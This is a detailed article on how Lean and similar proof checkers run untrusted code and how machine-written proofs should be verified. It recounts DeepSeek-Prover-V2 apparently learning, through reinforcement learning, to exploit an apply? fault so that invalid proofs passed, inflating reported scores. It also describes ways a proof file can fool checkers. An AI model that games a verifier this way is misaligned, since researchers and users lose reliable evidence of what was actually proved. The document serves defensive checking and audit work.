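# Proof checkers as executors of untrusted code: how to check a machine-written proof

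## What a proof checker runs and what it trusts

A proof assistant is a program that lets people write mathematical statements and their proofs as code, then checks the proofs. Examples include Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to verify software, and mathematicians later adopted it, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A non-profit, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), now develops Lean, and Lean's users maintain Mathlib, a large shared library of formal mathematics.

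Until recently a Lean proof usually came from a person who had worked on it for a long time and wanted it to be right. AI systems now write Lean proofs too, some of them far too long to read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in roughly 17 million lines of Lean, found with the company's model Claude. The Lean FRO ran its checker over the code and declared "full confidence" the next day. A month earlier OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers, around 45% of them with some Lean code. AI-written Lean code needs certain tests before anyone relies on it, and nobody has yet run them systematically for many of those papers, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog.

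Someone who cannot read the proof can rely only on the checker's verdict. To reach it, Lean first has to run programs that the file's author may have written.

### One file, from text to acceptance

Here is a complete Lean file.

```lean
import Helpers

theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

`Prop` is Lean's type of propositions and `∧` means "and", so the theorem `swap` states that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold. `Helpers` is a second file by the theorem's author. The lines after `by` are tactics, commands that build a proof step by step. Here, `constructor` splits the goal into its two halves, and each `exact` proves one half from the hypothesis `h`.

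*Elaboration and Compilation*, in the Lean Language Reference, explains that Lean processes a file one command at a time and that each command can change how Lean treats the next. Lean starts with the import line. It loads the compiled version of `Helpers`, a binary .olean file, and then runs any initialization code in `Helpers` and its own imports. This code, which authors write in `initialize` blocks, has access to IO, Lean's name for operations that reach outside the program, such as writing a file, starting another program or opening a network connection. So the author's code can run before Lean has parsed the theorem.

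The parser then turns the text of the theorem into a syntax tree. Authors can extend the parser with commands that introduce new notation, which takes effect from the next command on. Macros, which are functions that rewrite one piece of syntax into another, run next, and authors can add those too.

Lean's elaborator then turns the tree into a fully explicit expression in Lean's core logic, filling in everything the author left out. It looks up the procedure for each kind of syntax in a table, and authors can add procedures to that table. If several exist for the same command, Lean tries them in order until one accepts it, according to *Elaboration*, the Lean community's chapter on writing such procedures. These procedures can also use IO, though Lean's developers call this unusual in practice, apart from calls to external tools and solvers.

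Tactics run as part of elaboration. Here `constructor` and `exact` produce this:

```lean
fun p q h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

This is the proof term, the explicit proof object that elaboration produces. In Lean's logic a proposition is a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. A proof of "q and p" is a pair containing a proof of q and a proof of p. The term above is therefore a function that takes p, q and a proof `h` of "p and q" and returns the two halves of `h` in the opposite order. The tactics do not appear in it. Code that runs during elaboration and builds or changes proofs and definitions is called a metaprogram, and a tactic is the most common kind.

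The kernel, the small program that checks a proof term against the rules of the logic, runs only at this stage. It works out the term's type from those rules and compares it with the statement of `swap`. It does little else, since the elaborator has already supplied the omitted arguments and rewritten any recursive function into a primitive form. If the types match, Lean adds `swap` to the environment, its table of everything defined and proved so far. Later proofs can then cite `swap` by name without Lean checking it again. At the end of the source file, Lean writes the file's additions to the environment into a new .olean file. The data are laid out as they are in memory, so a later run can map the .olean file straight into its own memory.

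Of these steps, initialization, parsing, macro expansion and elaboration can run code from the file's author. The kernel check cannot, but it runs in the same operating-system process as the other steps. When Böving (2023), in *Vulnerabilities*, pointed out an automated report of a security hole in Lean, Lean developer Sebastian Ullrich replied that it could hardly be worse than the arbitrary IO that metaprograms are already allowed to perform. A tactic can delete files, send data over the network, or overwrite Lean's own memory, within the limits the operating system sets for the process.

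### The argument for a small kernel

People who recommend Lean usually answer that none of this affects the proofs. Their answer rests on the De Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, which requires a proof assistant to produce proof objects that a small, separate program can check. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a teaching text, describes this division of labour as "the tactic engine proposes; the kernel disposes". It then makes no difference how anyone found the proof, just as one multiplication is enough to check a stranger's claim that two numbers multiply to a given 400-digit number.

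*Trust*, a chapter of the online book *Type Checking in Lean 4*, gives the strong form of the argument, that tactics and other metaprograms "do not need to be trusted at all", because a metaprogram, however complicated, has to deliver a proof in the kernel's language. Anyone can therefore write an elaborate tactic, or train a neural network to write proofs, and an ordinary bug in either leads to a rejected proof rather than a false theorem.

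The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to be valid. According to the classic argument, it consists of the logic, the program that implements the logic, the compiler that built that program, the library the program uses for arithmetic on large integers, and the operating system and hardware underneath. The elaborator must also be trusted to translate statements, though not to build proofs. It decides which formal expression the author's text `q ∧ p` stands for.

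The kernel's approval also depends on axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. The three standard ones are `propext`, which makes two propositions equal when each implies the other, `Quot.sound`, which makes related elements equal once a relation has grouped them into classes, and `Classical.choice`, which picks an element from any collection known to have one. Most mathematics in Lean uses them freely, though `swap` needs none. An author may declare further axioms, and the kernel checks only that each is a well-formed statement. Lean records `sorry`, its placeholder for a missing proof, as an axiom called `sorryAx`, which yields any statement. Native evaluation, in which a proof relies on the answer of a compiled program, also enters as an axiom. The kernel accepts a theorem that rests on `sorry`, so it is up to the reader to ask for the list of axioms. Axioms with a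 legitimate purpose also add to what the reader must trust, and Rute (2025) wrote on Zulip, the Lean users' forum, that every axiom "makes the proof twice as hard to trust".

### Three hidden premises

The chapter *Trust* limits the argument to exported proofs, which are written out in a plain format that a separate checker reads. People who repeat the argument tend to omit this condition. Anyone who simply runs Lean on the file also relies on the parser, the elaborator and the rest of Lean, and in effect on the author's metaprograms, which run in the same process. Three more things must hold for the kernel's approval to apply to the theorem on the screen.

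One assumption is that the kernel receives all the data in proper form. In *PSA about trusting Lean proofs*, posted on Zulip in September 2023, Limperg (2023) showed that a few lines of metaprogramming could add a false statement with a bogus proof directly to the environment. The kernel never checked the entry, and Lean does not re-check what is already there. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard added that the command for listing axioms reported none. Mario Carneiro, who has written a separate kernel for Lean, had known of the trick for some time. He regarded it as inherent in Lean 4, which keeps the environment as ordinary Lean data, whereas Lean 3 kept it in an object that users could reach only through a fixed set of functions.

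By the next morning, a developer named Morrison had a prototype that caught the trick by sending the stored declarations through the kernel again. The released version, lean4checker, came out two days later. Within hours, Henrik Böving and Carneiro noticed that it skipped one kind of entry, and Morrison fixed this the same day. lean4checker still reads .olean files without validating their format, so a deliberately corrupted file could get past it. Joachim Breitner, now of the Lean FRO, pointed this out in the original discussion, and the manual still lists the limitation.

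The second premise is that nothing else in the process has changed. Breitner's view in 2023 was that protection against malicious proofs "seems simply impossible" where arbitrary code can perform arbitrary IO, including swapping the kernel for a tampered one. Carneiro thought it extremely risky to put a large untrusted program and a small trusted one in the same memory unless the programming language completely rules out stray writes, and he did not think that C++, Lean or OCaml did. Lean's developers have since acknowledged this danger. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), the notes to a corrective release, describes a soundness bug, a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can exploit it only by running a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel.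 The developers judged that the bug added no new danger, because such programs "already have other, blunter, ways" to get a bad proof accepted.

The result that reaches the reader must also be the kernel's own. The reader sees only a message on a screen or a line in a log, and Lean code can produce both. Carneiro pointed out that a file can easily redefine what `def` means, or what the command for listing axioms does. Anne Baanen observed that a Lean file could instead leave Lean's commands alone and overwrite lean4checker on the disk with a program that only prints a reassuring message. Morrison found this a little silly, because a C program can equally well replace the C compiler. As a simple remedy, Eric Wieser suggested keeping the checker on a read-only file system.

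None of this affects the argument's explicit premise that the kernel is correct. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) notes that no one ever reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel, but that the Lean 4 kernel gained features for speed and "some soundness bugs crept in". A serious one came to light in July 2026. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), an author could exploit it even against comparator, the strictest of the official checks, which builds a proof in a sandbox and replays it outside. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the elaborator would have rejected the ill-formed definition used in the exploit. Only a metaprogram that handed the definition directly to the kernel could get it through. So for ordinary users, the elaborator, which the classic argument ignores, had been making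 up for a missing check in the kernel.

Carneiro concluded in 2023 that Lean should be regarded as a "proof compiler". It turns high-level code into low-level proofs, which a separate small program should check in a separate process. On this view, Limperg's trick is not a soundness bug, because it bypasses the check without affecting the logic. That is a fair use of the term, but the trick can still deceive anyone who treats Lean's approval as the check.

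### Honest and malicious proofs

How much of this matters depends on who wrote the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* bases its advice on whether a proof attempt is honest or malicious. An attempt is honest when its goal is a valid proof. Honest authors make mistakes and their tactics may have bugs, but they do not write code whose only use is to get round the system. Malicious code is written to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the machine. The malicious category "includes un-reviewed AI-generated proofs and programs", so it covers most machine-written mathematics.

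The classification does not imply a motive. Training a model to get proofs accepted reinforces whatever gets them accepted, including exploiting a fault in the checker. This is usually called reward hacking, in which a trained system scores well by a route its designers did not intend. In the discussion quoted below, Rute made clear that he was not attributing a devious plan to the model. The effect on the checker is still the same, because a long search for acceptance probes the system much as an attacker would.

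The developers' advice fits awkwardly with the classification. They recommend comparator for a seriously malicious proof, but say it "should only be necessary for high risk scenarios", such as proof marketplaces and high-reward competitions. For everyday protection they suggest lean4checker, which is meaningful only if the proof's authors are not "very cunningly malicious". An unreviewed AI proof in an ordinary research paper meets the definition of malicious but is not among the cases they list for the strict check. Presumably this was partly because the strict check took more effort, and it now takes less. In October 2026, de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean 4.35 has a single command, `lake check`, which exports a project and re-checks it inside a sandbox. There now seems to be little reason to give an unreviewed machine-written proof a weaker check.

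### Who needs to worry

In 2023 the people who knew Lean best mostly thought the danger was remote. Limperg himself called it "probably not a big issue", and the most realistic abuse he could think of was academic fraud. Buzzard saw no motive for cheating among people who build a library of mathematics together, especially as a checker would expose them. Carneiro argued that it is basically impossible to write such an exploit by accident, because it requires interfaces that nobody uses in normal work. He thought that if a library turns out to contain one, the right response is to stop using anything from its authors.

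Shreyas Srinivas disagreed. He argued that people who verify software depend on many libraries, which have dependencies of their own, so one author's deliberate trick reaches them as a wrong result that nobody can explain. He compared this to npm, the JavaScript package registry, whose users rarely inspect the hundreds of packages they install. He also mentioned teachers and reviewers of anonymous papers. Jireh Loreaux answered that the problem was so far purely hypothetical, because no Lean project had hundreds of dependencies and nobody had tried to pass off a false proof. Both were right about their own subjects. Srinivas and Carneiro agreed on the remedy, an external checker that goes through everything, but disagreed about how urgent it was.

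Stronger checking became more urgent when machines began writing proofs. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, argued that AI trained by trial and error could easily find exploits and learn to repeat them, and that industrial users would want stronger assurance than Lean then offered. He cited a recent case in which Lean accepted invalid proofs from a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek because of a fault involving the common tactic `apply?`, with no metaprogramming in the file. Carneiro's reasoning still holds for people, who will not stumble on such a fault by accident. It is less reassuring for AI, because a training run makes millions of attempts and keeps the successes, so it may well find one.

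Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, a separate Lean kernel in Rust, doubted that one official tool would suit everybody. Fully replaying a large project is slow, which is acceptable for a high-profile result but not for a training loop or a website that grades exercises. He was also unsure whether the DeepSeek fault had harmed the model or only inflated its reported results. Rute thought it had probably done both. He agreed that full replays are slow and suggested a quick check for daily use and a full one every night or week.

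Outside mathematics, people have raised stronger concerns on weaker evidence. Jonathan Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, reported the July 2026 fault to a security mailing list as a threat to software supply chains. He pointed to Common Criteria, the international standard for certifying security products, whose highest level requires mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. If someone had used Lean for such evidence, he argued, the bug would have put it in doubt until a repaired kernel had re-checked it. He names no product to which this happened. On the forum LessWrong, *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug a wager* calls the matter a "potentially very significant AI safety risk" and offers a bet that within a year someone will publish an AI-generated proof of a seemingly significant result that passes comparator but contains a flaw that experienced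 Lean users will need at least 48 hours to find. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, agrees that running an author's code at compile time "alone makes the whole system unsound". But he checks AI-written Lean for custom elaborators and had not yet found an AI attempting such a thing.

That last observation deserves weight because it comes from someone who reads the code, but nobody will read 17 million lines. In July 2026 a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, passed both the Lean kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. Ramana Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, and no competition or prize was involved. The threat is no longer hypothetical in ordinary mathematics, though it is rare there as far as anyone can tell.

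### Opening a stranger's proof

A proof file can put the reader's computer at risk whether or not its theorem is true. Opening a Lean file in an editor runs the author's code, because Lean's editor extension immediately elaborates the file to show the state of each proof. In *algorithm for avoiding having my hard drive wiped*, Buzzard (2022) described searching 20 student projects for `run_cmd`, a command that executes code, before opening them to mark. Yakov Pechersky recommended a container, an isolated environment for running programs. Searching for one keyword is weak protection, because a Lean file can hold code in many places. By 2023 Buzzard was marking students' work in a virtual machine. He considered the danger to his hard drive "far more concerning" than forged proofs, though it had never caused him trouble.

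In June 2025 a Lean user proposed, in a discussion titled *lockdown mode* (2025), that Lean should block all side effects by default, including file access, new processes and internet access. Böving replied that anyone can already run Lean in a sandbox. Jovan Gerbscheid answered that most users won't, and that they are the ones who may run untrusted code. The technical objection was harder to answer. An author can link C code into a tactic, and Lean's own restrictions do not apply to C code, so the operating system has to enforce the ban, by different means on Windows, Linux and macOS. Markus Himmel warned that the Lean FRO already struggled at times to maintain Lean on its four main platforms. The proposer decided to try another approach.

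People who run AI-written Lean face the same problem even when no stranger is involved. Voss (2025), in *Can Lean REPL/LeanInteract be sandboxed?*, described a service that uses a language model to turn users' text into Lean and then runs it, and suspected that this let users execute arbitrary code. Ullrich pointed him to landrun, a Linux sandboxing tool that Mathlib's automatic builds use. The new `lake check` command also runs in a sandbox unless the user turns the sandbox off with `--inadvisably-no-sandbox`. The sandbox protects the check, but while it is safe to read the file beforehand in a plain text viewer, anyone who opens it in a Lean editor has already run its code.

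The two risks are connected in the checker. Lean's developers warn that once hostile code has taken over a machine, no later check on that machine can be trusted.

### Four questions for a full check

A complete check of a submitted proof has to answer four separate questions. A proof can pass on any three and still be worthless.

1. Which statement was proved? Rute gave an example of a file that locally redefines addition as multiplication. The theorem in it then reads as an absurdity about sums, although the kernel has quite properly accepted a truth about products. The file passes the ordinary build, the list of axioms and lean4checker.
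2. From which axioms? A theorem that rests on `sorry` can have exactly the right statement and a proof term that the kernel accepts.
3. Did a kernel accept the term? In Limperg's example the statement was plain and the list of axioms empty, but the kernel had never seen the proof. A replay catches this, provided that someone also confirms the theorem is among the things replayed. As Carneiro remarked, an .olean file with nothing in it is perfectly well formed.
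4. Did the answer come from a process that the submitter could not touch? If the submitter's code ran beforehand in the same process, or with write access to the checker's files, it may have supplied the other three answers itself. For extreme cases Niels Voss proposed two computers in 2025, a "work" machine that runs the tactics and a trusted one that receives only the finished proof.

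## Reading the verdict: unfinished proofs and hidden axioms

Most people who check a Lean proof start by running the file and reading Lean's output, and many stop there. This takes seconds or minutes, needs no extra software, and is usually enough for a careful colleague's proof. In 2025 it was not enough for proofs from a trained model, even though the files contained no metaprograms and did not alter Lean's memory.

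### A build without errors

`lake build`, the command that compiles a Lean project, prints messages and returns an exit code, a number that signals success or failure to the program that started it. A script that accepts a proof when the exit code is zero relies on the absence of errors. This catches many bad proofs, because Lean normally reports an error and the build fails if the text does not parse, a tactic fails or the kernel rejects the finished proof term.

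A missing proof, however, is not an error. Here is the theorem `swap` again, with the placeholder instead of a proof.

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  sorry
```

When a proof contains a gap marked `sorry`, Lean prints the warning "declaration uses 'sorry'" but the build succeeds. Lean allows this deliberately because people write long proofs by leaving gaps and filling them in later. It gives no warning for an axiom that the author declares by hand. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that once a file contains an axiom stating P, any prover can "prove" P by citing it. Rute had already met this problem in Graph2Tac, an earlier project of his, where the prover found an axiom of `False`, the proposition that has no proof. The researchers had not thought to check for it.

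A clean build also does not show that the theorem exists. Leni Aniva, who develops Pantograph, a tool that lets other programs control Lean, remarked that Lean "doesn't have a single message for 'this proof is not correct'". A script that searches Lean's output for signs of failure therefore has to recognize every message that can indicate one. A person can also miss a warning in VS Code, which marks at most 500 messages in a file, because a tactic that prints hundreds of suggestions can crowd it out.

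### Searching for "sorry"

The obvious next step is to reject any proof that uses `sorry`. A script can do this by searching the source text for the word or Lean's messages for the warning. People call both methods a "sorry scan".

A text search covers only the characters the author typed, so it misses a `sorry` in an imported file, an axiom under another name, and any `sorry` that a tactic inserts during elaboration. The tactic `apply?`, for example, searches the library for a theorem that fits the current goal. If a theorem settles the goal, `apply?` uses it. Otherwise it prints a list of partial matches and closes the goal with a `sorry` that never appears in the file, so that the author can get on with the rest of the proof.

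Lean users disagree about whether a tactic should behave like this. Eric Wieser defended it, arguing that a person still working on a goal does not want an error about it. Thomas Zhu thought `apply?` should leave the goal open, for the sake of human users as much as machines. Rute complained that Lean does not report which tactic inserted the `sorry`, which makes the gap hard to trace.

Searching the messages is better, because Lean issues its warning after elaboration, when an inserted `sorry` is already part of the proof term. But the search works only if Lean issues the warning and any software in between passes it on. AI laboratories usually run Lean through such software, often a REPL (read-eval-print loop), which takes Lean code as text, runs it and returns the messages. Wieser did not consider searching the messages a trustworthy way to check whether a proof is free of `sorry`.

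### What `#print axioms` reads

The command `#print axioms swap` reads the stored proof term of `swap`, follows every definition and theorem the term uses, and collects the axioms it finds. For the complete proof of `swap`, it prints that the theorem does not depend on any axioms, and for the version with the gap, it lists `sorryAx`.

Because the command reads stored proof terms, it lists gaps however they got in. These include a `sorry` from a tactic, a `sorry` in a lemma three files away, an axiom the author declared by hand, and the axiom that native evaluation adds. The command does not recheck any proof or compare the theorem with the one requested.

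According to Rute, a theorem should pass only if the command prints a list of axioms, which confirms that the theorem is in the environment, and the list contains nothing beyond the three standard axioms. A script that only searches the output for `sorryAx` is a weaker test. It accepts theorems that depend on other nonstandard axioms, and it accepts a theorem that does not exist, because the error message for an unknown name does not contain `sorryAx` either.

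### A skill that was a fault

On 30 April 2025 Lean users began discussing a new prover from DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) described two versions, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters, both trained partly by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean verified and 0 for any other. They reported that the larger model solved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, a set of formalised school-competition problems. On PutnamBench, which draws on the Putnam competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, it solved 49 of 658 with up to 1,024 attempts at each. They ran everything on Lean 4.9.0, from July 2024, and left out nine incompatible PutnamBench problems.

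Ren and colleagues also reported an unexpected result under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning". When the small model wrote code without first reasoning in words, it solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the large one had not solved, which brought the combined total to 62. These solutions often used two lemmas about cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, including infinite ones. They thought this technique let the small model handle problems that required careful manipulation of cardinals, and they printed two examples in an appendix.

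Their results table already looked odd. Without reasoning, the small model solved more PutnamBench problems than the large one at every number of attempts, with 23 against 16 at 1,024 attempts. In the same mode, the large model did better on ProofNet, a set of textbook problems. Letting the small model reason first cut its PutnamBench score from 23 to 11, although reasoning improved the scores almost everywhere else.

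Readers found the cause in the appendix. In the Zulip thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), Wang Jingting pointed out on 1 May that both printed proofs used `apply?` and proved nothing substantial apart from that step. Rute added that the one he looked at ignored most of the theorem's assumptions. Marco Dos Santos ran the first through the Kimina Lean Server, a checking service from the developers of a rival prover, which reported that it was valid only if `sorry` was allowed. Pietro Monticone tested both directly in Lean 4.9.0 and confirmed that they were incomplete.

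Auguste Poiroux, who maintains another tool for running Lean from a program, then ran all of DeepSeek's published miniF2F proofs through it on Lean 4.9.0 and found no problems. Monticone pointed to a proof in the validation half of the set that relied on an `apply?` that had not produced a proof. Poiroux's tool had missed it because it looked for the `sorry` warning, which Lean 4.9.0 had not issued. His check was otherwise independent of DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek had most likely relied on the same warning. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the prover's previous version, said that version relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new one should use the same mechanism.

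The missing warning was first blamed on the REPL, then on the number of suggestions that `apply?` prints, more than 800 lines for the miniF2F proof. On 2 May Zhu set up a fresh project on Lean 4.9.0, compiled the miniF2F proofs without a REPL, and still got no warning. The fault was in Lean's front end, which processes a file before the kernel receives a proof term.

The failure had two causes, which had to occur together. Lean distinguishes an ordinary `sorry` from a synthetic one, which it inserts itself after an error, in place of the part it could not process. It then suppresses further messages about the same theorem, because the author has already seen the error. `apply?` was inserting a synthetic `sorry` without reporting any error, so Lean suppressed the later messages when there was no earlier one to explain the problem. This alone would have hidden a gap in a proof. The second cause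 was a step that used lemmas about cardinal numbers. Lean sorts types into levels, or universes, to keep paradoxes out of its logic, and this step brought in a universe level that the theorem's statement did not mention. Lean could not add such a theorem to the environment, and it suppressed the message about this too. The build therefore ended with exit code zero and no warning, although the theorem was missing.

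Zhu published a small project in which a "theorem" stating `False` passed an automatic build in this way. The fault also hid ordinary mistakes. Monticone found that both printed proofs contained steps that fail even without `apply?`, although one of the proofs has broken indentation that DeepSeek may have introduced when copying it into the report.

Zhu first thought the cardinal lemmas were a coincidence. He changed his mind because the small model used them "completely out of the blue", in problems that did not call for them, and they were exactly what the fault required. This is good evidence that training had reinforced the combination, but it does not show that the model represented the combination as a trick. The reward would not have distinguished it from a real technique.

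### Two accounts of one fault

Two published papers differ on whether the result is a theorem. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, `apply?` reported success without producing a theorem that had passed ordinary kernel verification. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) describes theorems that compile but depend on a bad axiom, `sorryAx`.

Both are right, for different versions of Lean. Kim Morrison, who wrote the prototype of lean4checker, ran the same kind of proof through a tool that Rob Lewis had built for marking students' homework. On Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, the tool reported "Declaration not found in submission" because Lean had silently dropped the theorem. On Lean 4.15.0, the version Vamshi and Yang used, it reported "Proof contains sorry" because Lean adds the theorem and records the axiom. Vamshi and Yang are wrong only in applying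 their description to DeepSeek's original runs, where there was no theorem to depend on the axiom.

The papers and the forum also disagree about when the fault ended. The user RexWang found the silent failure only in Lean 4.12.0 and earlier, and Zhu gave the same limit. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that it affected versions before 4.20.0 and cite a change to Lean's source code. There were probably two separate repairs. The first, sometime after 4.12.0, stopped Lean from losing the theorem and its warning, but `apply?` still filled goals with `sorry`. A later change dealt with the tactic itself.

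The version matters to anyone re-checking old results, because the same proof fails in a different way on each.

| Check | Lean 4.9.0 | Lean 4.15.0 |
|---|---|---|
| `lake build` | succeeds, no warning | succeeds, with a `sorry` warning |
| Text search for "sorry" | finds nothing | finds nothing |
| `#print axioms` | error, unknown name | lists `sorryAx` |
| lean4checker alone | accepts | accepts |
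| Lewis's homework tool | theorem not found | proof contains `sorry` |

The lean4checker row may be the surprising one. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, a summary for the DeepSeek team, called the tool the gold standard in general but noted that it would not have caught this fault alone. On Lean 4.9.0, the .olean file that lean4checker replays did not contain the bad theorem. On 4.15.0, the file contains the theorem, and the kernel accepts it along with `sorryAx`.

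### Whether comparator would have caught it

Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend comparator, the strictest of the official checks, but say it does not address the `apply?` fault because that fault "operated below the tactic layer". If this were so, the gap would be serious, since the fault is the best-documented case of a model's invalid proofs getting past a check.

The claim is wrong because comparator examines the compiled result and ignores tactics. It looks for the theorem that the challenge asks for, compares its statement with the challenge's, and checks its axioms against a permitted list. On Lean 4.9.0 the solution would have contained no theorem of the required name, so there would have been nothing to compare. On Lean 4.15.0 the theorem would have been there but would have depended on `sorryAx`, which is not on the list. comparator should reject the proof in both cases.

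comparator did not exist in May 2025, so this is an argument from its design. A similar tool does supply a direct test. SafeVerify, by a Lean user who posts as GasStationManager, also takes a file with the wanted statement and a file with the submitted proof, replays the proof and checks the axioms. Its author adapted it to Lean 4.9.0 and ran it overnight on DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions. It rejected the `apply?` proof with the message that the theorem was "not found in submission". The criticism would be fair if directed at a bare replay with no list of the theorems that ought to be there.

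### From 49 to 47, and what became of the 62

The miniF2F results were barely affected. DeepSeek had published 439 solutions, 217 for the test half and 222 for the validation half. RexWang ran `#print axioms` on all of them in Lean 4.9.0, and 438 passed. SafeVerify gave the same result once its author found a machine with enough memory to check one unusually demanding proof. The failure was in the validation half, so the headline score of 88.9% (217 of 244 test problems) did not change.

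The PutnamBench result was harder to settle because DeepSeek had not published those proofs. On 6 May Kevin Buzzard, whose slide for an upcoming talk in Oxford said "about 40" problems had been solved, asked the forum for a better estimate. Rute replied that nobody outside DeepSeek knew, but he expected the final figure to be close to 49, because the suspicious pattern seemed to belong to the small model and the 49 came from the large one. By contrast, the trade news site InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, as saying that the forum discussion "suggests the PutnamBench proofs are nonsense" and rest on an implicit `sorry`.

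George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, had by then obtained the proofs from DeepSeek. On 3 June he reported that he had run SafeVerify on all 49 and all had passed. While reading them, he noticed that two of the formal statements contained errors that made the problems much easier. After he sent DeepSeek the corrected statements, the total fell to 47. The revised report gives 47 of 658, which is now the usual figure. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), for example, lists DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at 47 with 1,024 attempts and 22 with 32 attempts.

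The `apply?` fault did not cause the drop from 49 to 47. Both lost problems had valid proofs, but of statements that did not match the competition questions, and none of the checks in this section can detect that mismatch. Glazer correctly identified the mechanism of the fault but was wrong about the headline proofs.

The fault affected the additional 13. GasStationManager compared the two versions of the report and found an admission in the revised one that the small model used the fault to pass several PutnamBench problems. The combined total of 62 is therefore invalid, and the account of a skill discovered through reinforcement learning holds only if that skill was exploiting Lean 4.9.0.

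It is less clear whether the large model also exploited the fault. The revised report states that the behaviour is "noticeably absent" from the large model's output. GasStationManager doubted this, because the bad miniF2F proof had been published among that model's solutions. In the revised report, the number of problems solved in one validation category has dropped from 18 out of 18 to 17, and the proof is no longer in the download. However, Ren and colleagues note in the original report that they collected the validation solutions during training, when a 7-billion-parameter prover filled in the intermediate steps of a plan drawn up by a larger model. The bad proof has this shape, with `apply?` closing an intermediate step, so the small prover may well have written that line. If so, the exploit was already present in the stage that produced training data for the large model, which the discussion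 of training rewards below covers.

Other researchers had to work around the episode. *Prover Agent* (2025), which describes a system that combines several models to search for proofs, took DeepSeek's scores from the revised report. It also re-ran the experiments for a competing model, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, to make sure that the baseline contained no invalid proofs.

### An audit of every compiled proof

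In August 2026 Vamshi and Yang, of the University of Maryland, showed how much an axiom check can change a benchmark score. They wanted to know how much their new proof-search method improved on asking a model for many complete proofs, which they call whole-proof sampling.

Their method is a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible plans and concentrates on the branches that have done well. In each of four rounds, the program picks a promising branch, prompts the prover for four possible next steps in ordinary language, and has it write several complete Lean proofs for each. Each step's score combines the fraction of its proofs that compile without a detected `sorry` with a rating from the prover itself, since the main experiments use one model for every role. The score passes back up the tree and influences which branch the program picks next.

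They tried this with three provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, on miniF2F, PutnamBench and two physics benchmarks. For every proof that compiled under either method, they appended `#print axioms`, compiled it again, and discarded it if it depended on `sorryAx`. If a proof also contained the pattern known from the DeepSeek report, they removed the suspicious step and confirmed that the rest no longer compiled.

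DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on PutnamBench was the only combination of model and benchmark that failed the audit. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 659, with percentages calculated from the counts.

| Method and attempts per problem | Before audit | After audit | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof sampling, 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 (31%) |
| Whole-proof sampling, 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 (44%) |
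| Tree search, 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 (41%) |
| Tree search, 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 (43%) |

Between 30% and 40% of apparent successes were invalid, and slightly more in the larger runs. The invalid proofs had an even greater effect on comparisons. With 32 attempts, tree search seemed to solve 14 more problems than sampling, but the audit reduced that lead to 7. With 128 attempts, the lead fell from 26 to 15. Proofs containing `sorry` made up about half of the apparent gain from search at 32 attempts and about two-fifths at 128.

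The relative gain held up better. With 32 attempts, tree search solved 2.1 times as many problems as sampling before the audit and 1.8 times as many afterwards. With 128 attempts, the ratio rose from 2.4 to 2.5. Search does seem to help this model, but the evidence is thin, because the PutnamBench counts come from a single run and a few problems either way would change the ratios.

The audit also changes which model looks best. Before it, DeepSeek's model with tree search and 128 attempts appeared to have solved 44 problems, against 36 for Goedel's. The audit reduced DeepSeek's count to 25 and left Goedel's at 36. Quadrupling the number of plain attempts had seemed to gain DeepSeek's model five more problems, but four of the five were invalid. Its audited sampling scores, 9 and 10, match those that Ren and colleagues had published for the small model in its reasoning mode with the same numbers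 of attempts. This may be chance, as the Lean versions and problem sets differ slightly, but it is consistent with the view that the exploit had mostly inflated scores in the mode without reasoning.

Vamshi and Yang do not blame tree search for the problem, and the results support their caution. Except in the smallest sample, the share of invalid proofs is about the same for both methods, so tree search may just have found more proofs of every kind. One reason to suspect it is that its score rewards any step whose proofs compile, so a branch where the exploit works should attract more attempts.

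They ran Lean 4.15.0, which does issue a `sorry` warning for these proofs according to the forum's tests. They also used the Kimina Lean Server, which had correctly flagged one of DeepSeek's printed proofs in May 2025. The proofs still got through, most likely because the scan they passed was, by the paper's description, a scan of source text. Such a scan would miss every `sorry` that `apply?` inserts, on any version of Lean. If so, some of the 42 removals reflect the weakness of a text search more than the ingenuity of a model, and reading Lean's warnings might have prevented them.

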